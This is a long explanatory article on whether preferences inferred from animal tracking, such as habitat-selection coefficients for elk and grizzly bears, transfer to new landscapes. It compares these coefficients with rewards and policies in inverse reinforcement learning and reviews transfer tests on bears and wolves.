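# Do preferences inferred from animal movement transfer to new environments?

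## What do ecologists infer from movement, and what is claimed about rewards?

Habitat selection means that an animal uses some habitats more, and others less, than expected from their abundance alone. Ecologists study it by putting collars or tags on animals, recording where they go, and laying the positions over maps of vegetation, terrain and roads. A statistical model then estimates which features the animals seek out and which they avoid. Wildlife managers use these models to help decide which land to protect, and ecologists increasingly use them to predict how animals would move through places or future landscapes for which they have no tracking data. Applying a model there without refitting it is called transfer.

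Researchers in machine learning have a similar problem with drivers, robots and other agents. After watching an agent in one environment, they can either copy its actions or infer a reward, a numerical score for states or actions that they model the agent as trying to accumulate. They can then use the reward to compute what the agent would do elsewhere. A claim from the late 1990s is that the reward transfers to new environments better than the copied behaviour does. Ecologists have estimated something like animals' preferences for decades and have sometimes checked the estimates in new landscapes, so their results are evidence on this claim. How directly the results test it depends on what a habitat model estimates.

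### From GPS fixes to a fitted model

Between January 2006 and April 2009, 31 female elk in western Colorado wore GPS collars. *Relative Selection Strength* (Avgar, Lele and colleagues, 2017) uses part of their data as a worked example. Each collar recorded the elk's position at intervals, and every recorded position, or fix, in the period of interest counts as a used point. The 31 elk supplied 5,686 used points from the autumn hunting season, an average of just over 180 each.

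Used points alone can't show whether elk prefer a habitat. If half of the points lie in meadow, the elk may be seeking out meadow, or meadow may cover half the area. The analyst therefore draws a second set, called available points, usually at random from the area the animal could have used. The Colorado data had 13,652 available points, all within 3 km of off-highway roads. The analyst then reads the habitat variables at every used and available point off a map. The Colorado data had two variables, distance to a road and an index of habitat suitability from a separate model of other elk data.

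The usual next step is logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to explanatory variables, with used points coded 1 and available points coded 0. This looks suspect, because an available point may well be somewhere the elk has stood, so a 0 does not mean absence. Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling*, answer that the regression is only a computational convenience. What it approximates is a comparison of two distributions:

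use of habitat x = (availability of x) × w(x) ÷ (the same product added up over all habitats)

The division only makes the shares add up to one. The function w(x) is the resource selection function (RSF), which many ecologists now call a habitat-selection function, and it nearly always takes the exponential form

w(x) = exp(b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bpxp)

where x1 to xp are the habitat variables and each b is a selection coefficient. Raising x1 by one unit, with everything else fixed, multiplies w by exp(b1).

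Suppose an elk has 200 fixes, 100 in meadow and 100 in forest, and the analyst draws 10,000 available points, 2,500 in meadow and 7,500 in forest. The ratio of meadow to forest is one to one among used points and one to three among available points. A regression with habitat as its only variable therefore gives meadow three times the weight of forest, which makes the meadow coefficient ln 3, or about 1.10. The regression also returns an intercept of about −4.3. Doubling the number of available points moves the intercept to about −5.0 but doesn't change the coefficient. Ecologists drop the intercept because it reflects how many points the analyst chose to draw. The model then estimates that a meadow point is three times as likely as a forest point to attract the elk, but it doesn't estimate the absolute chance of either. With several continuous variables, the coefficients can't be calculated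 by hand, and the approximation is good only when there are many available points. Northrup and colleagues advise refitting the model with more and more available points until the coefficients settle.

For the real elk, Avgar and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 3.135 for habitat suitability, 0.428 for each kilometre from the road, and −0.406 for the interaction of the two. Each extra kilometre from the road therefore multiplies relative selection by exp(0.428), or 1.53, at a suitability of zero, but by only 1.02 at a suitability of one. In this model, distance from the road matters mainly in poor habitat. In a model that used a logistic curve instead of an exponential one for the same points, distance hardly mattered in the worst habitat and mattered more in better habitat. The logistic model fitted considerably better, though Northrup and colleagues have doubts about it too, because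 its estimates depend on the curve having exactly the assumed shape. Still, the reversal suggests that a selection coefficient can depend on the analyst's equation even before anyone applies it to a new place. It also depends on which other variables are in the model, and Avgar and colleagues warn that its interpretation "should not be thoughtlessly exported to other studies."

To export an RSF to a new landscape, ecologists keep w(x) and substitute that landscape's habitat availability. For the invented elk, meadow keeps its weight of three. The model then predicts that 82% of fixes will fall in meadow in a valley that is 60% meadow, and 14% in a valley that is 5% meadow. The method therefore accounts for changes in availability, but it assumes that the weight stays the same. In practice, the weight often changes with availability, which ecologists call a functional response. Northrup and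 colleagues reserve the word "preference" for selection when all habitat types are equally available, a condition that real landscapes rarely meet.

### What counts as available

A collar records only where an animal went, so the analyst has to decide which other places it could have gone, and the coefficients depend on that decision. In the elk example, half of the 200 fixes were in meadow. The available points came from the elk's home range, which was one quarter meadow, and this gave meadow a weight of three. The same fixes would have given a weight of nine if the analyst had drawn the available points from the whole mountain range, which was only 10% meadow. If the points had come from a strip of valley floor that was half meadow, the weight would have been one, and the elk would have appeared indifferent to meadow.

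The three answers address different questions, so none of them is wrong. *A plain language review and guidance for modeling animal habitat-selection* (Gerber, Setash and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme, which Johnson proposed in 1980 and which has four orders of selection. First-order selection is where a species or population settles in a large landscape. Second-order selection is where animals place their home ranges within that area. Third-order selection, the most common in the literature, is which habitat they use within a home range, and fourth-order selection is finer still, such as which food items or nest sites they choose. An analyst studying where mallards nest might sample available points from an area the size of one duck's breeding range, so that each duck has its own set. For mule deer in a national forest, the available points might come from the whole forest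 and be the same for every deer. Gerber and colleagues note that the deer design falls between the second and third orders, so the scheme is only a guide.

Avgar and colleagues describe identifying the available units as a major, unresolved problem. Every definition also assumes that the animal could physically have reached every point in the set. That assumption is false if a gorge cuts the animal off from a meadow, yet an RSF will score that meadow as highly as a similar one nearby.

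### Modelling one step at a time

Step selection functions (SSFs) narrow the problem by asking what the animal could have reached in a single move. From the elk's position at noon, say, and a collar that reports every hour, the candidates are the places an elk might be at one o'clock. Forrest, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive movement ecology using spatial simulations*, write the model as a product of two terms. In words:

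probability of the next location = (movement kernel) × (selection term) ÷ (the same product added up over all locations within reach)

The movement kernel describes how the animal would travel if habitat made no difference, usually through the distance it covers per step and the angles at which it turns. The selection term is typically the same exponential as in an RSF, applied to the habitat where the step ends. Suppose three places are within reach, with kernel probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the second is meadow, which has a weight of three, while the others have a weight of one. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives 31%, 56% and 13%, so the meadow is the most likely destination even though the first place has the highest kernel probability.

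To fit the model, the analyst pairs each observed step with a set of random steps from the same starting point, then uses conditional logistic regression to compare the step taken with those alternatives. In the integrated version (iSSF), the analyst estimates the movement kernel and the selection coefficients together. The analyst still has to choose which places count as available, and that choice now depends partly on how often the collar records a location, because an elk can reach far more places in a day than in an hour. Forrest and colleagues point out that the parameters of such models depend on the interval between recorded locations.

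A fitted SSF describes a single move, so analysts usually simulate many moves to map expected use. The computer proposes several steps from the movement kernel, picks one with probability proportional to the selection term at its end, moves the simulated animal there, and repeats. After enough steps, the share of simulated positions in each cell of the landscape is the predicted use. Cowan and colleagues used 50 simulated animals and 438,000 steps to make such a map for northern quolls (small carnivorous marsupials) in an Australian mining area. Analysts can avoid random sampling by dividing the landscape into cells, tabulating the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and solving for the long-run share of time in each, although this normally requires the animal's behaviour to stay constant.

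By contrast, simulated elk will rarely reach the meadow beyond the gorge, however attractive it is, if no chain of plausible steps leads there. An SSF map therefore reflects the layout of the land as well as the mix of habitats in it.

### Rewards, policies and a fenced pass

Another invented example helps explain the vocabulary of machine learning. An elk in a forest can walk to a clearing with a little grass, worth 1, or up to a bare ridge, worth 0. A pass leads from the ridge down to a rich meadow, worth 5. The walk ends at the clearing or the meadow.

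The numbers 1, 0 and 5 are the reward. The dynamics are the rules for how actions lead from one state to the next, including which places can be reached from where. In this example, the ridge leads to the meadow. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and an elk that wants grass will have a policy of climbing the ridge. The action value of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of what it makes possible later. Climbing to the bare ridge has no immediate reward, but its action value is 5 because the ridge leads to the meadow. Suppose someone then fences the pass.

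| Move from the forest | Immediate reward | Action value, pass open | Action value, pass fenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the clearing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To the ridge | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The fence changed the dynamics and, through them, an action value and the best policy. It left the reward column alone.

Policy copying, also called behavioural cloning, means learning to reproduce observed actions directly. A program trained on elk movements from before the fence went up would learn "from the forest, climb the ridge." Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Arora and Doshi (2021) define it in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, instead finds the reward that best explains an agent's policy or its recorded behaviour. They distinguish it from methods that never recover a reward. Besides the recordings, IRL needs a model of how the agent chooses, commonly that it acts optimally or nearly so,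 and in its classical form it also needs the dynamics. An observer who did not know about the meadow would have trouble explaining why elk climb a bare ridge.

### The claim and the reasoning behind it

The claim dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, the three-page paper that posed the problem of IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it and called the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, quotes this line. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the same idea as a presupposition. That label seems fair, since people have more often taken the idea as a reason to use IRL than set out to test it.

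Research on inferring rewards from behaviour included animals from the beginning. According to LessWrong's summary, one of Russell's motives was that the rewards of humans and animals can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from what they do. Ng and Russell's abstract mentions finding the reward that a "natural system" is optimizing, and the McGill slides give bee foraging and birdsong as examples.

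Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after the change, and a computer can work out a new policy from it. If the new environment contains states that the agent never visited, the reward may only need extending to cover them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate this with a driver crossing a city. A program that has copied the driver's turns has no example to follow at an intersection the driver never reached, while one that has inferred that the driver prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route. They add that small copying errors accumulate and lead the program into situations for which it has no examples.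 *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a worked comparison in which a policy moved directly to a new environment produced "quite meaningless behaviors".

The city example slightly overstates the advantage of inferring a reward over copying a policy. A program that copied the policy "take the road with the higher speed limit" would also work at an unfamiliar intersection. How well a copied policy transfers depends on whether it is tied to particular places or to features that recur elsewhere, and habitat models use features that recur.

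The elk's real reward stays the same when the fence goes up, but an observer has only an estimate of it. Someone who saw elk climbing the ridge could assign a reward of 5 to the ridge itself. That estimate would explain the climbing, but it would still predict that the elk go to the ridge after the fence went up, as the copied policy does. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write that a reward can "in principle" transfer, because behaviour in a single environment usually determines the reward only in part. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the case for transfer with fewer reservations. It accepts that imitation can work in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but calls IRL crucial when the target environment has different dynamics, as when a car trained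 on a closed test track has to drive in city streets.

The claim is comparative: an inferred reward should predict behavior in a new environment better than a copied policy does. Suppose a reward inferred in one valley predicts 60% of the elk's choices in the next valley, and a policy copied from the same location fixes predicts 40%. The claim holds, even though both models predict poorly. It would fail if the figures were 80% and 85%, although both models would then predict well. A habitat model that does badly in a new landscape shows that something did not transfer, but not whether an alternative would have done worse. Testing that requires building both models from the same data and trying them in the same new place.

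### Three kinds of prediction

A claim that a model predicted well can refer to an easy test or a much harder one. Forrest and colleagues sort predictions by domain (the place, period, landscape layout and species that supplied the data) and by how far the environmental conditions lie from those in the data. Three of the resulting cases matter most here.

The easiest test uses held-out data from the same area. The analyst sets aside some location fixes or, preferably, all the data from some animals, then fits the model to the rest and checks it against the held-out data. This can expose a model that has memorised its data. But the available habitats and the routes between them are the same, so a policy that copies the animals' behaviour is at no disadvantage compared with an inferred reward. A good score is therefore no evidence that the reward would transfer better to a new environment.

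Prediction in a new area with similar habitat is harder because the animals are different individuals and the patches lie in different places. A copy tied to particular locations would fail there, but one tied to habitat features might do well.

The hardest case is an area where the mix of habitats is new. A mine, a fence or a few decades of warming can create such a mix without any change of location, and Forrest and colleagues count altered layouts and future periods as outside the domain even when the coordinates are the same. They also describe tools that measure how far each cell of a map lies from the conditions in the tracking data, and they apply one to data from 14 water buffalo in northern Australia. The tool gives a continuous score, and they describe their cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar conditions as illustrative.

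However, a score for individual cells can miss a change in the proportions of habitat. In the invented valley, every cell is meadow or forest of a kind the elk already knew, so a cell-by-cell comparison would find nothing unusual. But the share of meadow is 60% rather than 25%, and the forecast of 82% meadow use depends on elk there still giving meadow three times the weight of forest.

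## Is a habitat coefficient a reward or a policy?

If the weight on meadow measures what an elk gets from standing in a meadow, there is little reason to expect it to change in a new valley. But if it partly reflects where the meadows led in the old valley, it may change whenever the routes do.

### The soft choice rule beside the SSF

Economists and machine learning researchers share a rule for agents that usually, but not always, take the best option:

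probability of an action = exp(its action value) ÷ (exp(action value) added up over all possible actions)

Adding one unit to an action's value multiplies its odds against any other action by exp(1), or about 2.7. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to derive this rule. Economists assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action also carries a random payoff that the agent can see and the observer can't. Machine learning researchers instead give the agent a bonus for behaving unpredictably, although Rawat and Rust doubt that real individuals care about being unpredictable. The full rule divides the action values by a noise level, which the examples below set to one. In a one-off choice, an animal with the same rewards but twice the noise would have half the log-odds.

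A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts in an action value:

action value = immediate reward + discount factor × expected value of what comes next

Now take an elk that could step just as easily to a meadow as to a ridge, where the two places are alike in every other variable. The movement kernel of the SSF cancels out of the comparison. Each model then gives an expression for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

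SSF: log-odds of meadow over ridge = selection coefficient for meadow

Soft choice rule: log-odds of meadow over ridge = action value of meadow − action value of ridge

If the elk follows the soft choice rule, both lines describe the same choices, so the coefficient equals the difference in action values. Rawat and Rust give the second line for choice models in general. No ecological paper seems to have applied it to SSF coefficients, so the match is an inference from the two formulas rather than an established result. Writing out both parts of each action value gives

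coefficient = (reward of meadow − reward of ridge) + discount factor × (value of what follows meadow − value of what follows ridge)

The coefficient is a pure difference in rewards only if the second term is zero. That happens if the animal looks just one step ahead (a discount factor of zero) or if both places lead to equally good futures. *Deep PQR* (2020), which presents a method for estimating rewards, describes the first case in IRL, where the action value equals the reward when the discount factor is zero.

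The movement kernel does not account for the second term, because it covers only one step and contains nothing about the places that come within reach afterwards. If the elk climbs the ridge because of what lies behind it, that attraction goes into the coefficient. *Integrated step selection analysis* (2015) could suggest otherwise, since it defines the selection function by where an animal would be "in the absence of movement constraints". So could *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (2026), which describes the SSF as factoring out general movement so that only habitat effects remain.

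The size of the second term for real animals is an empirical question. Two spots fifty metres apart often give access to much the same places an hour later, so the values of their futures may nearly cancel. They won't cancel where a step commits the animal, as at a river crossing, a gap in a fence or the start of a migration route. Habitat also comes in patches, so a step into meadow usually brings more meadow within reach. A meadow coefficient would then include some of the value of the meadow beyond that step, and less of that value in a landscape with smaller patches.

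### A lake behind the ridge

Suppose an animal chooses between a meadow, with a reward of 1, and a ridge, with a reward of 0. Each leads to only one other place. One leads to a lake, with a reward of 3, and the other to bare ground, with a reward of 0. Future rewards are not discounted.

| | Lake behind the ridge | Lake behind the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Action value of meadow | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
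| Action value of ridge | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Log-odds of choosing meadow | −2 | +4 |
| Probability of choosing meadow | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Both landscapes contain the same amount of every habitat, and the animal's rewards are the same in both, yet the coefficient changes sign. On the usual reading, which Forrest and colleagues follow, a positive coefficient indicates relative preference and a negative one relative avoidance. An ecologist working in the first landscape would therefore report that the animal avoids meadow, while one in the second would report that it strongly prefers meadow. Adjusting for the amount of each habitat wouldn't reconcile the two reports, because the amounts don't differ.

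An animal that looked only one step ahead would have log-odds of +1 (a probability of 0.73) in both landscapes, and its coefficient would match its reward difference. At intermediate discount factors, the coefficient in the first landscape is 1 minus three times the discount factor, so it is negative when the discount factor is above one third.

An RSF has the same problem. If the four habitats have equal areas and we record each animal once at each of its two stops, the RSF coefficient for the lake relative to bare ground is +2 in the first landscape and +4 in the second, although the true difference in reward is 3 in both. No animal chose directly between the lake and the bare ground. Animals recorded at the lake had already chosen the ridge or the meadow, so the lake's coefficient only reflects the strength of that earlier choice.

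The ecologist in the first landscape also can't recover the rewards by thinking harder about the same data. Write m for the reward of meadow minus ridge, and k for lake minus bare ground. The first landscape shows only that m − k = −2, and many pairs of numbers satisfy that:

| m (meadow minus ridge) | k (lake minus bare ground) | Probability of meadow, lake behind ridge | Probability of meadow, lake behind meadow |
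|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

All three rows fit the first landscape perfectly but give different predictions for the second. Reading the coefficient as a reward gives the top row, which makes the same prediction as a copied policy. Data from the second landscape add the equation m + k = 4, which can't determine m and k by itself either. Together, the two equations have one solution, m = 1 and k = 3. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward, up to a constant, in more general cases.

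The same ambiguity arises beyond this example. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) restates a theorem from econometrics that rewards producing the same choices under the same dynamics can differ only by moving value between a state and the states that follow it. The top row of the table is an example, since it rewards the animal on the ridge for the lake it is about to reach. In general, Kang writes, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same situation, but doesn't directly show how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

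Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward is the logarithm of each observed choice probability. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and satisfies every equation of the model. In a new environment, however, it gives every situation a value of zero, regardless of which situations lead to which others, so the future never influences the predicted choice. Wherever the animal faces the same options, the model predicts the old choice probabilities. This reward is in effect a copied policy, even though an analyst could report it as an inferred reward.

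Economists usually choose among rewards that explain the behavior equally well by assuming they know the reward of one action in every situation. Kang's example is Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the model includes the cost of a new engine, so it doesn't have to be estimated. This approach works badly for the animal with the lake. Once on the ridge, the animal can only go to the lake, so the analyst would need to know what the lake is worth before starting. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can go unnoticed because the model still fits perfectly, even though its predictions for a changed environment may be inaccurate.

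Real tracks contain more information than this. If an animal sometimes stands between a lake and bare ground, its choices there show directly which it values more. A home range will often include some meadows with water behind them and some without, which can allow the same comparison as the two landscapes. But the analyst has to include what lies beyond the step in the model. SSFs typically describe the habitat where the step ends, and sometimes at its start or along its path.

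### What published work has proved

Ecologists have long treated habitat selection as a choice among options. In *The application of discrete choice models to wildlife resource selection studies* (1999), Cooper and Millspaugh brought in models from economics in which the probability of selecting a resource depends on its attributes and those of the other available resources. *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement* (2016) also describes a step-selection function (SSF) as a model of the discrete choices an animal makes at each time step. An economist would call these models static because they treat each choice separately.

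In 1987, Rust extended the static model to choices that affect later ones, producing dynamic discrete choice, the version that researchers have connected to IRL. *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* proves that these models generalize maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method based on the soft choice rule. The paper applies its model to three years of movements by migratory herders in Ethiopia, a problem unusually close to habitat selection. The model considerably outperformed other approaches on those data, and it is meant to simulate the herders' behavior under changes in resources, access rules or climate.

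Kang and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) both prove the stronger result that the two models are the same. When the noise in one model matches the unpredictability bonus in the other, the same reward and discount factor produce the same action values and the same policy. No amount of recorded behaviour could then distinguish an agent with hidden payoffs from one with a taste for variety.

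"Generalize" and "the same" probably differ because researchers have used the name maximum-entropy IRL for more than one formula. *Deep PQR* criticises a version that scores a whole track by adding up its immediate rewards. It argues that this version tends to treat the action value as the reward, so the estimated reward absorbs information about the environment, a problem known as environment entanglement. Reading a habitat coefficient as a reward is the same mistake. Using IRL therefore doesn't guarantee that a study avoids it, and anyone comparing an SSF with an "inferred reward" needs to check which formula produced the reward.

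*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that one form of maximum-entropy IRL and three estimators from economics all solve the same type of optimization problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) uses a shortcut from economics that estimates the policy first, then works back to the reward. On standard tests this was up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy IRL, with no loss in the quality of the recovered reward. A fitted SSF is already an estimate of the policy, so an ecologist who wanted a reward could start from it, but would still need the dynamics and some way of resolving the ambiguity.

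The nearest thing to a published bridge between SSFs and IRL is a paper on fish. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, describe an animal by its passive dynamics, meaning how it would move if no state were better than another, and by a cost-to-go for each state, meaning all the costs it can expect from there on. Their formula, in words, is

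probability of the next state = (passive probability) × exp(−discount factor × cost-to-go) ÷ (the same product added up over all states)

This has the form of an SSF. The passive dynamics take the place of the movement kernel, and the negative of the discounted cost-to-go takes the place of the weighted habitat variables. Schafer and colleagues also write the cost-to-go as a weighted sum of features. Unlike SSF analysts, they then use the passive dynamics to subtract the expected future cost from the cost-to-go, which leaves the immediate cost.

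Schafer and colleagues' simulation shows the difference between immediate cost and cost-to-go. The immediate cost was zero when a simulated animal headed the same way as its group, rose as it turned away, and stayed at 5 for every heading more than about 25 degrees off. The cost-to-go still differed among those headings, because an animal facing further from the group's direction needs more steps to turn back. A coefficient fitted to the moves would therefore have shown a preference among headings with the same immediate cost. After the subtraction, the estimated immediate costs generally matched the true ones. However, Schafer and colleagues knew the passive dynamics of their simulated animals exactly, but had to assume them for the real guppies in the same paper.

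Schafer and colleagues compare their estimates to the relative selection probabilities of resource selection models, since both methods recover only differences. They don't derive the SSF from their model or discuss what a habitat coefficient would mean in it. They suggest adapting the model to free-ranging animals by using a proper movement model for the passive dynamics and adding environmental variables to the cost-to-go. With both changes, the first stage of their method would look very much like an iSSF.

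The terms used in this area don't help distinguish rewards from policies. *Learning from lions* (Cobb, Markham and Roberts, 2017) infers a "utility function" from GPS tracks of lions in Zimbabwe, assuming that a lion accelerates in whichever direction utility rises. The model doesn't include planning. If a lion headed for a ridge in order to reach water, the model would attribute the water's attraction to the area around the ridge, so this utility behaves more like an action value than a reward.

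### What the coefficient gains from habitat features

A habitat coefficient is still much more portable than a memorised route, because the selection function, as Northrup and colleagues define it, depends on environmental variables rather than particular map coordinates. An SSF can score any landscape for which the analyst has the same map layers, even if the animal never faced that set of options. For example, it can assign a probability to each of three meadows on a hillside with no ridge.

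Features can also carry information about the future. Suppose the ecologist adds a variable for whether a lake lies one step beyond each option, and fits the model to data from both landscapes. If the coefficients are 1 for meadow and 3 for a lake beyond, the log-odds of choosing the meadow are 1 − 3 = −2 in the first landscape and 1 + 3 = +4 in the second, so the model predicts the right choice in both. This model is a policy with no reward or planning in it, yet it transfers as well as the reward does, provided that the data included lakes on both sides. It would go wrong if the lake were two steps away, or if someone fenced the lake off and the map layer still showed water.

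So the three kinds of model lie on a scale, and a model can move along it as the analyst adds features:

| Model | What it contains in the example | Where it can be applied | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based policy | "At this fork, go north" | Places in the data | Any new place |
| Feature-based policy | "Choose ridge over meadow 88% of the time" | Anywhere with ridges and meadows | A change in what they lead to |
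| Reward | Meadow 1, ridge 0, lake 3, bare ground 0 | Anywhere with known dynamics | A wrong reward or a wrong map of what leads where |

SSFs belong in the middle row, and those with features describing what lies beyond a step belong nearer the bottom. Most of the ecological record is therefore evidence about feature-based policies. When an SSF succeeds in a new landscape, it shows that a policy can transfer without anyone inferring a reward. The classification depends partly on an assumption about the animal, because someone who believes that it looks only one step ahead can move the same SSF to the bottom row without changing any coefficients.

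The bottom row has its own drawback, because a reward predicts nothing until it is combined with a description of what leads where. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* calculates the value of each state from a list of rewards at possible goals and a matrix of how close every state is to every other. The same matrix can be used when the goals change, but a fence or a new road would require a new one, and an ecologist would have to work out how close the states now are for the animal.

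Economists make nearly the same distinction, between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which infer preferences. Rawat and Rust accept that reduced-form models can predict some changes if past data contain enough relevant variation. They give Denmark as an example where this variation is missing, because its tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has rarely changed much. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and calculated how they would respond to other tax rates. These responses were calculated rather than observed after a tax cut, but the same reasoning applies to elk. A feature-based policy needs data in which the important feature varied, while a structural model replaces some of that variation with assumptions.

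For some changes to a landscape, the prediction is the same whether the coefficient is a reward or a policy. If someone put a salt lick worth 1 in the meadow of the first landscape, the log-odds would go from −2 to −1 under every candidate reward in the table, and an ecologist who added 1 to the fitted coefficient would get the same answer. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain predictions hold in this way even when the data don't determine the reward. If the lake moved instead, the candidate rewards would give different predictions.

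## How well do models fitted in one landscape predict another?

Ecologists have tested feature-based habitat models in new landscapes on bears, wolves, turtles, seals and seabirds. Some of the transferred maps got perfect scores, and others did worse than guessing. But a perfect score can mean less than it seems because of how ecologists calculate it.

### How to score a map

Because an RSF or SSF predicts only relative use, ecologists usually check whether it ranks places correctly. They divide the new area into ten classes of equal size, from the lowest predicted use to the highest, and count the recorded animal locations in each. Spearman's rank correlation measures how consistently the counts rise with predicted use. It is 1 if every class holds more locations than the class below it, about 0 if there is no trend, and −1 if the order is reversed. Habitat modellers call this correlation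 the Boyce index. A continuous version replaces the ten classes with a window that slides along the range of predicted scores, and compares each window's share of the locations with its share of the map.

The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen used point has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen available point, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that scores every used point above every available point has an AUC of 1. Models normally can't reach 1 with tracking data, because many available points lie in habitat as good as that at the used points.

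The rank correlation ignores how steeply the counts rise. Two invented maps show how much this matters:

| | Share of locations in each class, lowest to highest (%) | Rank correlation | Share in the top half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 9.1, 9.3, 9.5, 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3, 10.5, 10.7, 10.9 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 0.52 |
| Map B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 15, 33, 20 | 0.99 | 85% | 0.73 |

Map A has its classes in perfect order, but the best tenth of the land holds barely more locations than the worst tenth. A manager choosing land to protect would want map B, because its top two classes hold more than half of all locations, even though those two classes are in the wrong order and the correlation is therefore less than perfect.

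### Grizzly bears in neighbouring mountains

Sells, Costello and colleagues (2023), in *Grizzly bear movement models predict habitat use for nearby populations*, started from iSSFs they had fitted separately to 65 bears in the Northern Continental Divide Ecosystem in Montana. The bears' collars recorded locations every three hours between May and November. The models' seven variables were vegetation greenness (an index of food); terrain ruggedness; distance to forest edge; the densities of forest edge, streamside habitat and buildings; and distance to land more than 500 metres from a road.

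Sells and colleagues applied the models, without refitting them, to three other grizzly populations in the northern Rockies, in the Selkirk, Cabinet-Yaak and Greater Yellowstone ecosystems. In each area, they ran 100 simulations of 5,000 steps with every model, picking each step from 11 candidates, for a total of 32.5 million steps per area. They added up the results for each sex, divided the map into ten classes and overlaid the GPS locations of real bears from 2010 to 2021. They merged the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak maps because the two areas overlap and had fewer data. The paper reports 651,827 locations from 240 bears, although its breakdown by area and sex adds up to 633,198 locations from 238. More than 80% of the locations came from Yellowstone.

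| Bears | Rank correlation | Locations in the top half of the map | Locations in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak, females | 1.0 | 75.0% | 24.6% |
| Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak, males | 1.0 | 58.2% | 14.1% |
| Yellowstone, females | 0.96 | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Yellowstone, males | 1.0 | 76.3% | 28.8% |

A map drawn at random would have about 50% of locations in its top half and 10% in its top tenth. The transferred maps were much better than that for three of the four groups, but only slightly better for males in the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak area, even though the correlation for those males was perfect. If points in the same class count as ties, the percentages imply an AUC of between 0.55 and 0.57 for those males, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the females there. The Yellowstone females had the lowest correlation but were far easier to predict than the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak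 males.

The males' map also failed in July and August, the main berry season, when the correlation was −0.41. Bears tended to be more common in the classes with lower predicted use. In the other seasons the correlation was above 0.89, and pooling the seasons hid the failure. Females in the same area had correlations above 0.79 in every season. In Yellowstone, the correlation was also low for females in 2019–2021, at 0.38. When Sells and colleagues scored individual watersheds, the poor results came mostly from small ones at the edges of the study areas, where there were few bears and few locations.

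Sells and colleagues mainly suspect that the greenness variable, which all of the male models included, caused the summer failure. Greenness separated good habitat from poor in Montana, but the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak mountains are wetter and green nearly everywhere. Median greenness in almost every class was about the same as in the whole area. Greenness also predicts huckleberries poorly, and the years when the males' map did worst were generally good huckleberry years. The models describe the whole period from May to November, so they couldn't have represented a seasonal switch to berries anyway. Land far from roads was also scarcer in these mountains, which may have changed how males used it. These explanations came after the results, and Sells and colleagues don't rule out small samples as the cause.

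The training area shares ecological regions with both test areas. The region that covers all of the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak area also covers 26% of the Montana training area, and the drier region that covers nearly all of the Yellowstone area covers 16% of it. Most of the test was therefore closer to predicting for a new area with similar habitat than for a truly new mix of habitats. But this overlap doesn't predict where the male models would work better. They worked better in Yellowstone, even though almost all of the males in the training data lived west of the Continental Divide, on the side nearer the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak mountains.

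### Wolves spreading through the Great Lakes states

A growing population allows another kind of test, because animals keep arriving in places that supplied no data. Wolves began to recolonise northern Wisconsin in the late 1970s. In 1995, Mladenoff, Sickley and colleagues published *A Regional Landscape Analysis and Prediction of Favorable Gray Wolf Habitat*, which compared areas where packs had settled with areas that had no packs. Road density and the complexity of the boundaries between land cover types were the best predictors. The resulting map gave every place a probability of being favourable to wolves. This is a model of second-order selection, since it concerns where packs establish territories rather than how individual wolves move.

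The gray wolf model was fitted to only 14 packs. *Predicting gray wolf landscape recolonization* (Mladenoff, Sickley and Wydeven, 1999) tested it against 13 packs that had settled since. According to Sickley and Wydeven (2008), the model continued to perform well.

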